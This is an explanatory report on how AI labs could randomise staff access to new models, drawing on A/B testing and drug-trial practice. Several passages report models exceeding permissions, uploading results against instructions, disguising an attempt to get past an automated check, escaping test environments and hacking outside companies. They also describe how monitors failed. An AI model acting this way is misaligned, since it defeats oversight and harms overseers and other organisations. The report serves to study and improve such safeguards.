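# Randomised internal deployment of new AI models: measuring uplift and misbehaviour among a lab's own staff

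## What randomised internal deployment is

In randomised internal deployment, an AI company chooses at random which of its employees get its new model first, and compares their work with that of the employees still waiting. Suppose a lab with 800 technical staff has just finished a model. It could give all 800 access at once, or it could start with the 50 people who ask most insistently, watch for trouble, and add more each week. With randomised deployment, it would instead give the model to 400 staff chosen at random and leave the other 400 on the previous model for a month.

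Each of these choices is internal deployment, which here means the use of an AI model by the staff and systems of the company that built it, whether or not the public also has it. Many writers define the term more narrowly. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve it for systems available exclusively to the developing organisation, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, do much the same. The legal analysis *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this exclusivity can be temporary or permanent. Under such a definition, internal deployment would end on the day of public release even if staff kept using the model in the same way. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, also count a released model if employees have a version with greater capabilities,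 more access or weaker filters. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) instead defines the term by the work a model does, and covers models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data and running evaluations. The broader definition used here is more practical for a trial, which may well still be running when the public gets the model.

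A staged rollout gives a few people access first, such as 50 eager volunteers, and adds more only after the model has passed checks. It is meant to limit damage, since fewer users mean fewer places where something can go wrong. Randomised internal deployment keeps the stages but chooses at random who gets the new model, or when. If 400 of 800 staff are drawn, they form the new-model group and the other 400 form the comparison group. AI labs have documented staged access for their own staff, but randomising that access is so far only a proposal, and there is no public report of a lab having done it.

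Similar methods have been proposed or used elsewhere. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run experiments on how AI access changes human performance. One of them called phased product rollouts an underused opportunity, because companies often cannot give a new product to everybody at once anyway and could vary the order by design with little extra effort. Software companies and drug developers have long released products in stages. In a trial registered as *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, a large technology firm randomised access to AI tools among its own employees, though these were sales and support staff rather than people who build models.

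### Why internal use carries its own risks

A lab's staff usually have its best model weeks or months before anyone outside does. For example, Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

During that period, the model often has quite different access from a customer's chatbot. Kwon and Casper list permissions that a company may grant only internally: reading proprietary code, writing experimental code, launching training runs, and using other internal AI systems. Employees may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions. Some use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request because the developer has left out the usual training to refuse harmful ones.

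Stix and colleagues gave two reasons to expect safeguards to be generally weaker inside a lab. They argued that safeguards often make a model less capable, which puts pressure on a company to loosen them for its own researchers. They also argued that concern for its reputation gives a company less reason to invest in the safety of a tool its customers never see. They presented this as speculation because outsiders knew little about what labs did.

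The access to code and training runs matters most, because it lets a fault outlast the model that caused it. Staff might use the new model to write training code, generate practice data and grade answers for its successor. If the model corrupts any of these, by accident or otherwise, the successor may inherit the flaw and then help build the model after that. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. The customers, outside researchers and journalists who scrutinise public products are also not in a position to notice it.

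In January 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, urged labs to test for such abilities before giving staff widespread access to a model. Its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* noted that many labs' safety policies centred on tests before public release. That timing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer, but tests run after staff have started using an AI model cannot prevent harm during that use.

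The same applies to a randomised rollout. The random draw comes after the first safety tests and cannot replace them, because the 400 people with the new model are working on the lab's real systems. However, the lab knows who every user is, can record their sessions, and can withdraw the model within an hour if it has prepared to do so.

### The two questions

A lab would run such a rollout to find out how much the new model helps, and what it does that earlier tests missed.

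A model's uplift is the change that access to it causes in people's output, speed or quality of work. The word has other uses too. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the UK AI Safety Institute has used it for help that AI gives to bad actors, and OpenAI for changes in performance from one model version to the next. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because "uplift" suggests improvement, and some of these studies find no gain, or a loss. In this report, uplift can be positive, zero or negative.

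Uplift is also always relative to a baseline. In the 800-person lab, the comparison group keeps the previous model, so the trial measures what the new model adds to the old one. If both models save an engineer ten hours a week, the uplift is zero, however useful they are. One person's uplift also differs from AI R&D acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up the lab's overall progress in building AI. Engineers who write code twice as fast may wait longer for computers to run it, so the lab's progress may speed up by less than their coding does.

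The second question concerns misbehaviour, meaning actions by a model that its user or developer did not want and would not have approved, such as exceeding its permissions or gaming a test. Misbehaviour need not involve anything like malice. Delaney and colleagues exclude ordinary failures, such as a model writing bad code because the task was too hard for it, and that distinction is useful here too.

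OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows what tests can miss. The company had opened limited, monitored internal access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one evaluation, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it also submitted them to a public code repository, following the benchmark's general instructions. In another case it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to the problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, partly because earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle and this one kept trying. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, strengthened the monitoring and then restored limited access.

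A lab can discover that a kind of misbehaviour exists by watching a small group closely, without randomising. A comparison group helps when the lab wants to know whether the new model misbehaves more often than the old one in the same work. If staff choose their own model, the keenest users may give the new one their longest tasks and widest permissions, so a high count of incidents could reflect those tasks as much as the model. Randomly assigning staff to models lets the lab compare the two counts with more confidence, provided it monitors both groups equally closely.

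A lab has good reasons to measure both uplift and misbehaviour before releasing a model more widely, whether to the rest of its staff or to the public. While few people have the model, a pause disrupts little work, and the lab can still fix the problems it finds. The lab also needs to consider the two results together. A new risk is harder to justify if the uplift is small, but a large uplift means that staff will soon entrust more work to the model, so even rare misbehaviour will affect more of the lab's code. The lab has to make these measurements before everyone has the new model, because after that there is no comparison group left.

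### The result nobody can observe

Suppose one of the 400, an engineer, completes 13 code changes in her first month with the new model. Whether the model helped depends on how many she would have completed that month without it. Nobody can observe that number, because she had the model. Statisticians call it the counterfactual, and every method of measuring an effect needs a substitute for it.

Comparing a staff member's month with a new model to her previous month without it can mislead, because the month the model arrives may also bring a deadline, a reorganisation or new tools. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates the problem with a headache that goes away after an aspirin. The headache might have gone away anyway, so the same person before and after counts as two different cases.

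Colleagues who do not have the model are another possible substitute, but early volunteers differ from everyone else. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company who chose for themselves when to take up AI coding tools. Even before adoption, the early adopters submitted far more code changes than other developers, by nearly two standard deviations. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have attributed this existing difference to the tools. The researchers therefore measured how each developer's output changed from earlier months, relative to colleagues whose use of AI had not changed, and found a rise of about 12% at adoption. They say they still cannot determine the exact size of the effect without random assignment.

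Suppose that 200 enthusiasts at the 800-person lab would each complete 12 changes a month on the old model, the other 600 staff would each complete 8, and the new model adds one change a month for everybody. If only the enthusiasts get the new model, they complete 13 each and the rest complete 8. The new model accounts for 1 of the 5 changes separating the groups, and the other 4 come from differences between the users that existed before they got it.

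Suppose the lab instead picks 400 of the 800 staff at random to get the new model. Each group should include about 100 enthusiasts, and without the new model both groups would average 9 changes. The new-model group therefore averages 10 and the comparison group 9, and the gap of 1 matches the model's true effect. Nobody has to identify the enthusiasts, because random selection balances, on average, skill, seniority, project difficulty and any other differences between people, including traits the lab has never thought to record.

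In symbols, let *Y<sub>i</sub>*(1) be the result person *i* would have with the new model and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(0) the result the same person would have without it. For *n* people, the average effect is

$$\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\right]$$

τ is the average, over everyone, of the difference between a person's result with the new model and their result without it. The lab sees only one of the two results for each person, so it cannot calculate τ directly. If it assigns people at random, the average result in the new-model group minus the average in the comparison group is an unbiased estimate of τ. The result can be a count of completed changes, a quality score, or the number of times a person's sessions produced misbehaviour.

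*A First Course in Causal Inference* uses a simulation to show how misleading a comparison can be without random assignment. It simulates 500 patients and a treatment that does harm on average, with an effect close to −0.5. A "perfect doctor" knows in advance how each patient will respond and treats only those who will not be harmed. The treated patients then score 2.17 points higher than the untreated, so the treatment appears to be very beneficial. When a doctor assigns treatment by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true effect. Letting staff choose whether to use a new model would create the same kind of bias if they are good at judging whether it suits their work.

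The groups are alike on average, but any single draw can be uneven. If 110 of the 200 enthusiasts land in the new-model group, the gap in the example becomes 1.2 instead of 1. Because the lab knows the odds of each assignment, it can work out how large a gap chance could explain. It assumes that the model made no difference to anyone, so that each person would have had the same result in either group. It then redraws the groups thousands of times on a computer and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. The statistician Ronald Fisher set out this reasoning in 1935.

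The formula assumes that each person has just two possible results. This assumption fails if one person's access changes a colleague's output, which is likely among people who read and reuse one another's code, or if the lab updates the model during the month.

Randomising also makes the comparison fair only for the people and tasks included in the draw. METR (2026) ran a trial in which 57 software developers submitted tasks and were randomly told whether they could use AI on each one. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low, because the missing people and tasks were the ones with the most to gain from AI. A lab can avoid part of this problem by drawing from its whole staff list. Its comparison group also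 keeps a fairly recent model, which staff will probably accept more readily than having no AI.

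## Staged release in software companies and drug trials

Software companies and drug developers both give new products to a few people first and use randomised comparisons to decide whether to go further. Software companies move quickly and automate most of these decisions because they can usually withdraw a bad feature within minutes. Drug developers start with very few people and wait, since they cannot remove a drug from someone's body. An AI lab that gives a new model to its own staff can borrow from both approaches, though neither fits perfectly.

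### How software companies test a feature

Employees of software companies often use a new feature before customers do, a practice called "dogfooding". They find the obvious faults, but they are not typical customers, and companies usually don't compare them with a group that lacks the feature.

The company may then try a canary release, named after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The company sends a small share of users to the new version, typically 1% to 5% according to GrowthBook's *Canary releases for AI models*, and watches for crashes, errors and slow responses. If something goes wrong, it returns those users to the old version, a step called a rollback.

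The company runs an A/B test to find out whether the feature is any good. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) describes how users are randomly assigned to version A, the existing product, or version B, the same product with the change, and stay with that version on every visit. In one test at Microsoft's search engine Bing, version B let advertisers add extra links to their ads. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and some measures of user engagement got worse, probably because the ads took up more space. When the team showed fewer ads to compensate, the feature still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year, and users were no worse off.

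Revenue was the goal of that test. Page load time is an example of a guardrail metric, which the company is not trying to improve but does not want to harm, as *A dirty dozen* (Dmitriev and colleagues, 2017) explains. An AI lab could use completed work as its goal and the number of times a model exceeds its permissions as a guardrail.

Companies test changes this way because their staff are bad at predicting what will work. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. People at an AI lab may be just as overconfident about a model that has done well on benchmarks.

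### Increasing the share of users

Most companies release a change to a growing share of users in steps, which they call ramping up. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, studied this at LinkedIn, which ran over 5,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment took four steps of about six days each to reach all users. Xu and colleagues thought this was wasteful, because staff waited about as long at 5% as at 50% even though the two steps serve different purposes.

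The early steps limit damage, and the 50% step measures the effect. If *q* is the share of users with the new version, the variance of the measured effect (the square of its typical error) is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{q(1-q)}$$

This is smallest when *q* is one half. In the 800-person lab, the expression is about 17 when 50 people get the model and 4 when 400 do. The typical error is the square root of the variance, so it is about twice as large with 50 users as with 400.

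A small first stage is also likely to miss rare faults. If a fault affects 1 in 200 users in a week, a group of 50 has a 22% chance of encountering it, compared with 87% for a group of 400. The lab can use its first 50 users to catch gross errors, but a week without problems in that group does not show that the model is safe.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend releasing the feature to 50% of users as soon as the risk looks small, and staying there for at least a week, because a single day's results mostly reflect heavy users and some effects fade once the novelty wears off. After that, the company may pause at 75% to check that its servers can handle the load, or withhold the feature from 5% of users for a month or more to see whether the effect lasts.

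Keeping a feature at a small share of users can do more harm than expanding it sooner. Suppose a feature reduces revenue by 1% among the people who have it. Giving it to 10% of users for two weeks loses more revenue than giving it to 50% for two days, and at LinkedIn only the two-day test had enough data to detect the loss.

LinkedIn automated these decisions with a formula for the risk of moving to share *q*:

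$$R(q) = |\delta| \times g(r) \times h(q)$$

Here δ is the relative change in a metric, such as revenue, and *r* is the share of users whom the feature affects. The functions *g* and *h* return *r* and *q*, but never less than a set minimum. Without this minimum, severe harm to a handful of users could count as negligible. The people responsible for each metric decide how much risk is acceptable. Every day, an algorithm tests the possible shares of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and recommends the largest one whose risk is acceptable.

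Xu and colleagues replayed this algorithm on 484 past experiments. It took 71% of them to the 50% step, in about half the time staff had taken, and stopped the other 29% as too risky. It would have cleared 58% of the experiments after one day at 5%, and a full week of data would not have reversed any of those decisions.

### Checking that the experiment works

A company can check its system for running experiments by giving two groups the same product, which is called an A/A test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 5% of such tests will show a difference by chance. If many more do, the assignment or the analysis is faulty. An AI lab could run an A/A test before its new model is ready by assigning staff to two groups at random, leaving both on the old model, and comparing their work for a few weeks. This would also show how much people's output varies when nothing has changed.

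Another check is to count the people in each group. If a company planned a 50:50 split and the data contain noticeably more people from one group, the experiment has a sample ratio mismatch. *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) calls this one of the most useful indicators of faulty data. Mismatches are also common. *Enterprise Experimentation with Hierarchical Entities* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about 10% of analyses of one type at LinkedIn had one.

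With very large groups, a ratio of group sizes below 0.99 or above 1.01 probably means a serious problem, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*. A lab with 800 staff needs a wider margin, because tossing a coin for each person could easily produce a split of 414 to 386, a ratio of 1.07.

If the lab instead draws exactly 400 names, it should check how many people from each group appear in the results. Suppose the logs cover 395 people from the new-model group but only 330 from the comparison group. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The logging software may have failed on the old model, or some people may have stopped using AI out of annoyance at not getting the new one. The 70 missing people may well differ from the 330 who remain, so the comparison is no longer fair.

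### How drug trials increase exposure

Drug developers test a new drug on people in three main phases. Phase I tests whether the drug is safe enough to continue and what dose people can tolerate, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug seems to work in patients and which dose is best. Phase III compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group, often hundreds or thousands of patients, to measure benefits and less common side effects.

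Phase I trials generally raise the dose step by step. *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677* describes a typical case with 24 volunteers in five successive groups. The dose was 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in the first group and 1, 2, 4 and 6 in the later groups. Before each increase, a small committee had to review the previous group's safety data and approve the next dose.

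Researchers can also stagger treatment within a group. In the snakebite drug trial *TRUE-1*, the plan for one group was to treat a single volunteer, known as a sentinel, and wait at least 24 hours before treating the other seven. In the next group the wait was 72 hours.

A disastrous drug trial in London in 2006 showed why spacing between participants matters. On 13 March, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody designed to stimulate the immune system. Six received the drug and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later treated the men, reports that staff started the infusions 10 minutes apart, but severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after the drug. Within 16 hours, all six men given the drug were in intensive care with failing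 lungs and kidneys. All six survived.

According to the timetable in the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the first man received the drug at 8:00 and the other five between 8:20 and 9:00, which left little chance to react. No headache started less than 50 minutes after a dose, so the earliest possible warning was at 8:50, just as the fifth man's infusion was due to begin. Waiting a day after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five.

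Animal studies had found no toxic effects, and an adviser had considered a dangerous immune reaction but thought the risk was low. Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee queried the 10-minute gaps. The Royal Statistical Society recommended that researchers justify the interval between volunteers in advance and state how long safety test results take to come back. The trial also showed why that delay matters, since an outside laboratory analysed blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions and its results came too late to guide treatment.

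CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reported that a British government panel recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to only one person. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then issued its own guidance, and revised it in 2017 after a volunteer died in a French trial, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* treats sentinel dosing, in which one person receives the drug before the rest of the group, as normal practice, and researchers need a good reason to skip it. They must also review the data before treating the rest of the group, and again before raising the dose.

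An AI lab could let one team use a new model for a few days before the rest of the new-model group gets it. The right gap depends on how long harm takes to appear and be noticed. If code reviewers usually need three days to find a serious fault, a one-day gap would be too short, as the gaps between volunteers' doses were in the TGN1412 trial.

### Who decides whether to continue

Many larger drug trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts independent of the company running the trial. They review the results as they come in and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. They are often the only people who can compare the groups' results while it is under way. *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, traces the idea to a 1967 proposal. The concern was that people closely involved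 in a trial may not be objective about worrying results. Managers who have promised their colleagues a new model could also find it hard to be objective.

A committee is especially useful when harm is hard to attribute. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft update, notes that a single case of certain rare conditions may be enough to implicate a drug. But some heart attacks among older patients would happen anyway, so somebody has to compare the groups. Likewise, one attempt by a model to disable the software that monitors it is reason enough to act. The old model also causes file deletions, so judging the new model on those requires a comparison.

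The FDA warns that a committee may be impractical in a short trial, which can finish before the members have met. It suggests planned pauses, for example before each dose increase. A lab running a one-month rollout could schedule a pause before each increase in the number of users so that the committee can review the data.

### Stopping rules and repeated looks at the data

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, that pauses or ends a trial. Some rules are simple counts. The EMA says that a trial in healthy volunteers should stop giving the drug after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after two people in the same group have severe but less serious reactions. Researchers must also say beforehand whether the stop is temporary or final.

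Rules based on a statistical comparison are trickier. Suppose the lab's trial runs for five weeks and the new model makes no difference. If the lab tests for a difference once, at the end, using the 5% threshold, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests every week and stops at the first significant result, the overall risk rises to about 14%, because each test is another opportunity for a false alarm. The risk is lower than the 23% that five independent tests would give, because each week's data include those of the weeks before.

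Group-sequential methods correct this by setting a stricter threshold at each planned look, so that the total risk stays at 5%. The statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that is extremely strict at first and then relaxes. For five evenly spaced looks, the figures are:

| Look | Total false-alarm risk so far, testing at 5% each time | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
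|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |

Pocock's method lets the lab stop early on less extreme evidence, but requires a stronger result at the end. O'Brien and Fleming's method requires very strong evidence to stop early and leaves the final test almost unchanged.

These thresholds depend on a schedule, and staff with a live dashboard will look whenever they like. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) offers A/B testers a solution, in the form of tests that remain valid however often people check. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and repeatedly bets that the two groups differ. If they do not differ, and the odds are fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The lab can therefore declare a difference whenever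 the gambler's money reaches £20, and its total false-alarm risk will be no more than 5%. In symbols, if *M<sub>t</sub>* is the gambler's money at time *t* and α is the acceptable risk, then when there is no difference

$$P\left(M_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\ \text{for any } t\right) \le \alpha$$

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested a method of this kind on simulated surveys with no real effect, checking the results after every 10 respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false alarms, while the always-valid tests kept the false alarm rate below 5%. Software companies already use such methods. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a service that Adobe built on them in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*. However, an always-valid test generally needs more data to detect the same effect than one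 that checks the results only once.

A lab can reasonably stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. If it wrongly concludes that a model is helpful, it may rebuild its work around a tool that does nothing, whereas wrongly suspecting harm loses it a few days to an investigation. The lab might therefore use the O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for benefit and an ordinary 5% test for harm every week. Weekly 5% tests give a false alarm 14% of the time, and about half of those alarms would point towards harm, so the lab would needlessly pause a harmless model about 7% of the time. That seems acceptable because the looser test would catch a dangerous model sooner.

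LinkedIn made the opposite choice in its early steps. Xu and colleagues allowed up to a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a feature that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a safe one. If the evidence was still unclear after seven days, their algorithm recommended going ahead. They accepted this because LinkedIn could identify bad experiments quickly. A lab should not copy those settings for a model that can do lasting damage, and it would be wiser to wait when the evidence is unclear.

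### Where the comparisons break down

A lab's internal trial differs most obviously from a website's A/B test in size. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend at least thousands of users for an A/B test, and few labs have that many technical staff. A lab can hope to detect large effects, but not the tiny changes that matter to a search engine.

A model also has no fixed dose. In a drug trial, researchers decide how many milligrams a volunteer receives, whereas one engineer may ask a model ten questions a day and another may let it work unattended all night. The number of users is therefore a poor measure of exposure. A lab can get closer to dose escalation by limiting what the model may do. At first it might only read code, then propose changes for a person to approve, and later work alone. It is best not to expand these permissions and add users in the same week, because if misbehaviour then rises,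 the lab will not know which change was responsible.

Unlike TGN1412, which harmed the men who received it, a model can harm people who never use it. One engineer's session could damage customers' data or code that the whole company shares. Starting with a single user therefore does not limit the harm to one person the way sentinel dosing does. Comparing the groups may also miss such harm, because if the shared code breaks for everyone, both groups get less done and the new model looks no worse than the old one.

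Rollback is also a weaker safeguard for an AI model than for a website. GrowthBook, which sells experimentation software, recommends automatic rollback when a guardrail metric clearly worsens, but notes that a model can give false answers without triggering the usual error alerts, so companies need to measure the quality of its output. And returning users to the old model does not reverse what the new one has already done. If the new model has changed a training dataset or, as in OpenAI's 2026 incident, submitted something to a public repository, somebody has to find and undo each action, and some cannot be undone. Before giving anyone access, the lab needs to set up logging of everything the model does and backups of whatever it can change.

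Unlike typical phase I volunteers, a lab's staff work for the company whose product they are testing. This makes it harder for them to refuse to take part, which raises questions of consent that rarely arise in a software company's A/B tests. Employment may also affect the data, because an engineer whose manager championed the new model may hesitate to report that it deleted her files. The lab therefore cannot rely only on voluntary reports to learn about harm.

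## How AI labs give new models to their own staff

The most useful public account of a staged rollout inside an AI lab is OpenAI's July 2026 description of a model that it gave to staff, withdrew and then restored. OpenAI and Anthropic have since said more about what must happen before their employees can use a new model, partly because models under test had broken into other companies' systems.

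### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use of the model under monitoring, but did not say how many people had access or how it chose them.

While working on the NanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, the model found a better schedule for the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. It spent about an hour getting around a restriction on outside access and then, against its instructions, uploaded the result to a public code repository.

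OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, so withdrawing the model from staff could not stop the method from spreading. Six later record-setting entries cited the submission, and over that period the record fell from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. That entry credited OpenAI's model for the idea.

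In the second case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automated check blocked its first try, so it disguised the next one to get past the check. It disclosed this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that approving actions one at a time is not enough for a model that works for days, because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

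After pausing access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the failures, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in later use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions, which it had tended to lose track of in long sessions.
- It built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions in a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if it was a false alarm.
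- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model searched its user's other machines for a lost resource and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out, which seems to be the main reason the case was minor.

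OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and was adjusting them to interrupt staff less often.

In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details. But he objected that a model that will break its restrictions whenever it can to finish a task is still badly misaligned, even if it is caught more often. OpenAI had also changed the model's training, but did not claim to have removed this tendency.

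### Tests that reached other companies

That same month, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune article (Gioino, 2026), reports that the models had escaped a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation, and that they also breached a second company. Claude models hacked three companies during Anthropic's own tests. These incidents happened during testing, which comes before staff use a model for everyday work.

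Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that models inside the labs may not have had much safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not say which. He also suggested that the evaluations labs publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. That is one reason to measure a model's behaviour in real internal work as well as in tests.

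Both companies have acknowledged that safeguards were off. As Gioino reports, OpenAI said it had intentionally not enabled them during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its later report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic said its models had been running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. (A classifier here is a program that detects dangerous requests or answers.)

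A lab has to switch off the safeguards that make a model refuse requests when it tests how much damage the model could do in an attacker's hands. This doesn't justify switching off monitoring, which can record what the model does without making it less capable.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", its highest category of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

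OpenAI had already accepted part of this argument in its *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025. The framework required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, whether or not the company planned to release it. For models at the next level down, "High", it required the company to reduce the risks before deployment.

### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

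OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The table below summarises the fuller account in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

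| Stage | Use of the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and research use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' ordinary work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by the public and by other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

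During research, OpenAI relies on isolating its models because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. It trains its most capable models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environment. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

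Deciding to give that instruction can take much longer. On 20 September, a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access, and the model sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the work did not stop until about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI says its system now pauses the work automatically if a model reaches the internet. A lab planning the gap between its first users and the next group should allow for the full time between a model's first bad action and the moment somebody stops it.

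OpenAI calls the move from research to internal deployment a major change in risk. After the move, staff can use the model in an internal version of ChatGPT, for example, and the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack, source code and infrastructure. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easily a monitor can tell what it is doing. A model that writes its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security limits. Others use the new model to rerun employees' past sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see how it tends to behave.

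Once staff have the model, OpenAI uses the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as it does for the public. It generally requires employees who use Codex to turn on a reviewer that sends risky-looking actions back to the user for a decision. It monitors everything its most capable models do, especially for attempts to send confidential information outside the company. Before a public release, staff review the alerts from internal use to check whether the model's behaviour has changed.

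If OpenAI applies these rules consistently, they address an earlier criticism. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, an essay based on public materials, warned that labs were using powerful unreleased models for important work, such as writing security-critical code, with little monitoring. Outsiders still can't check whether OpenAI follows most of the new rules. On the day OpenAI published them, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company, alleging that its agents broke out of their test environments at least 80 times and asking the court to order safeguards.

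OpenAI has said less about how access spreads once the internal stage begins. The rules cover which models staff may use and how the company monitors them, but a trial also depends on who gets the model in the first week and who gets it later.

### What is known about Anthropic

In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic outlined a plan to test a model for signs of misalignment and, if it found any, to rewind part of the training and try again. The company would begin rolling out the model in earnest only when the model appeared well aligned. This rollout would include use in Anthropic's own research as well as release to customers, with substantial monitoring still in place.

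*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* quotes Anthropic as saying that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Many employees were therefore using a model that was still changing. This would complicate a trial, because if the model improved partway through, the result would reflect a mixture of two versions.

The same paper mentions a test of Anthropic's internal safeguards, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities. A model could exploit such weaknesses without setting off an alert, so an internal count of misbehaviour may be too low.

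Access at Anthropic may also spread gradually. *If it's not safe for the public*, by Brinton, reproduces a METR chart that dates each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could use it. That date would hardly be needed if everyone got each model on the same day. The chart does not show who got access first, or why.

### Waiting before internal use

Some proposals would withhold a new model from all staff for a fixed time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests a legal minimum of 10 days, possibly rising to 90. Each checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, would have its own waiting period.

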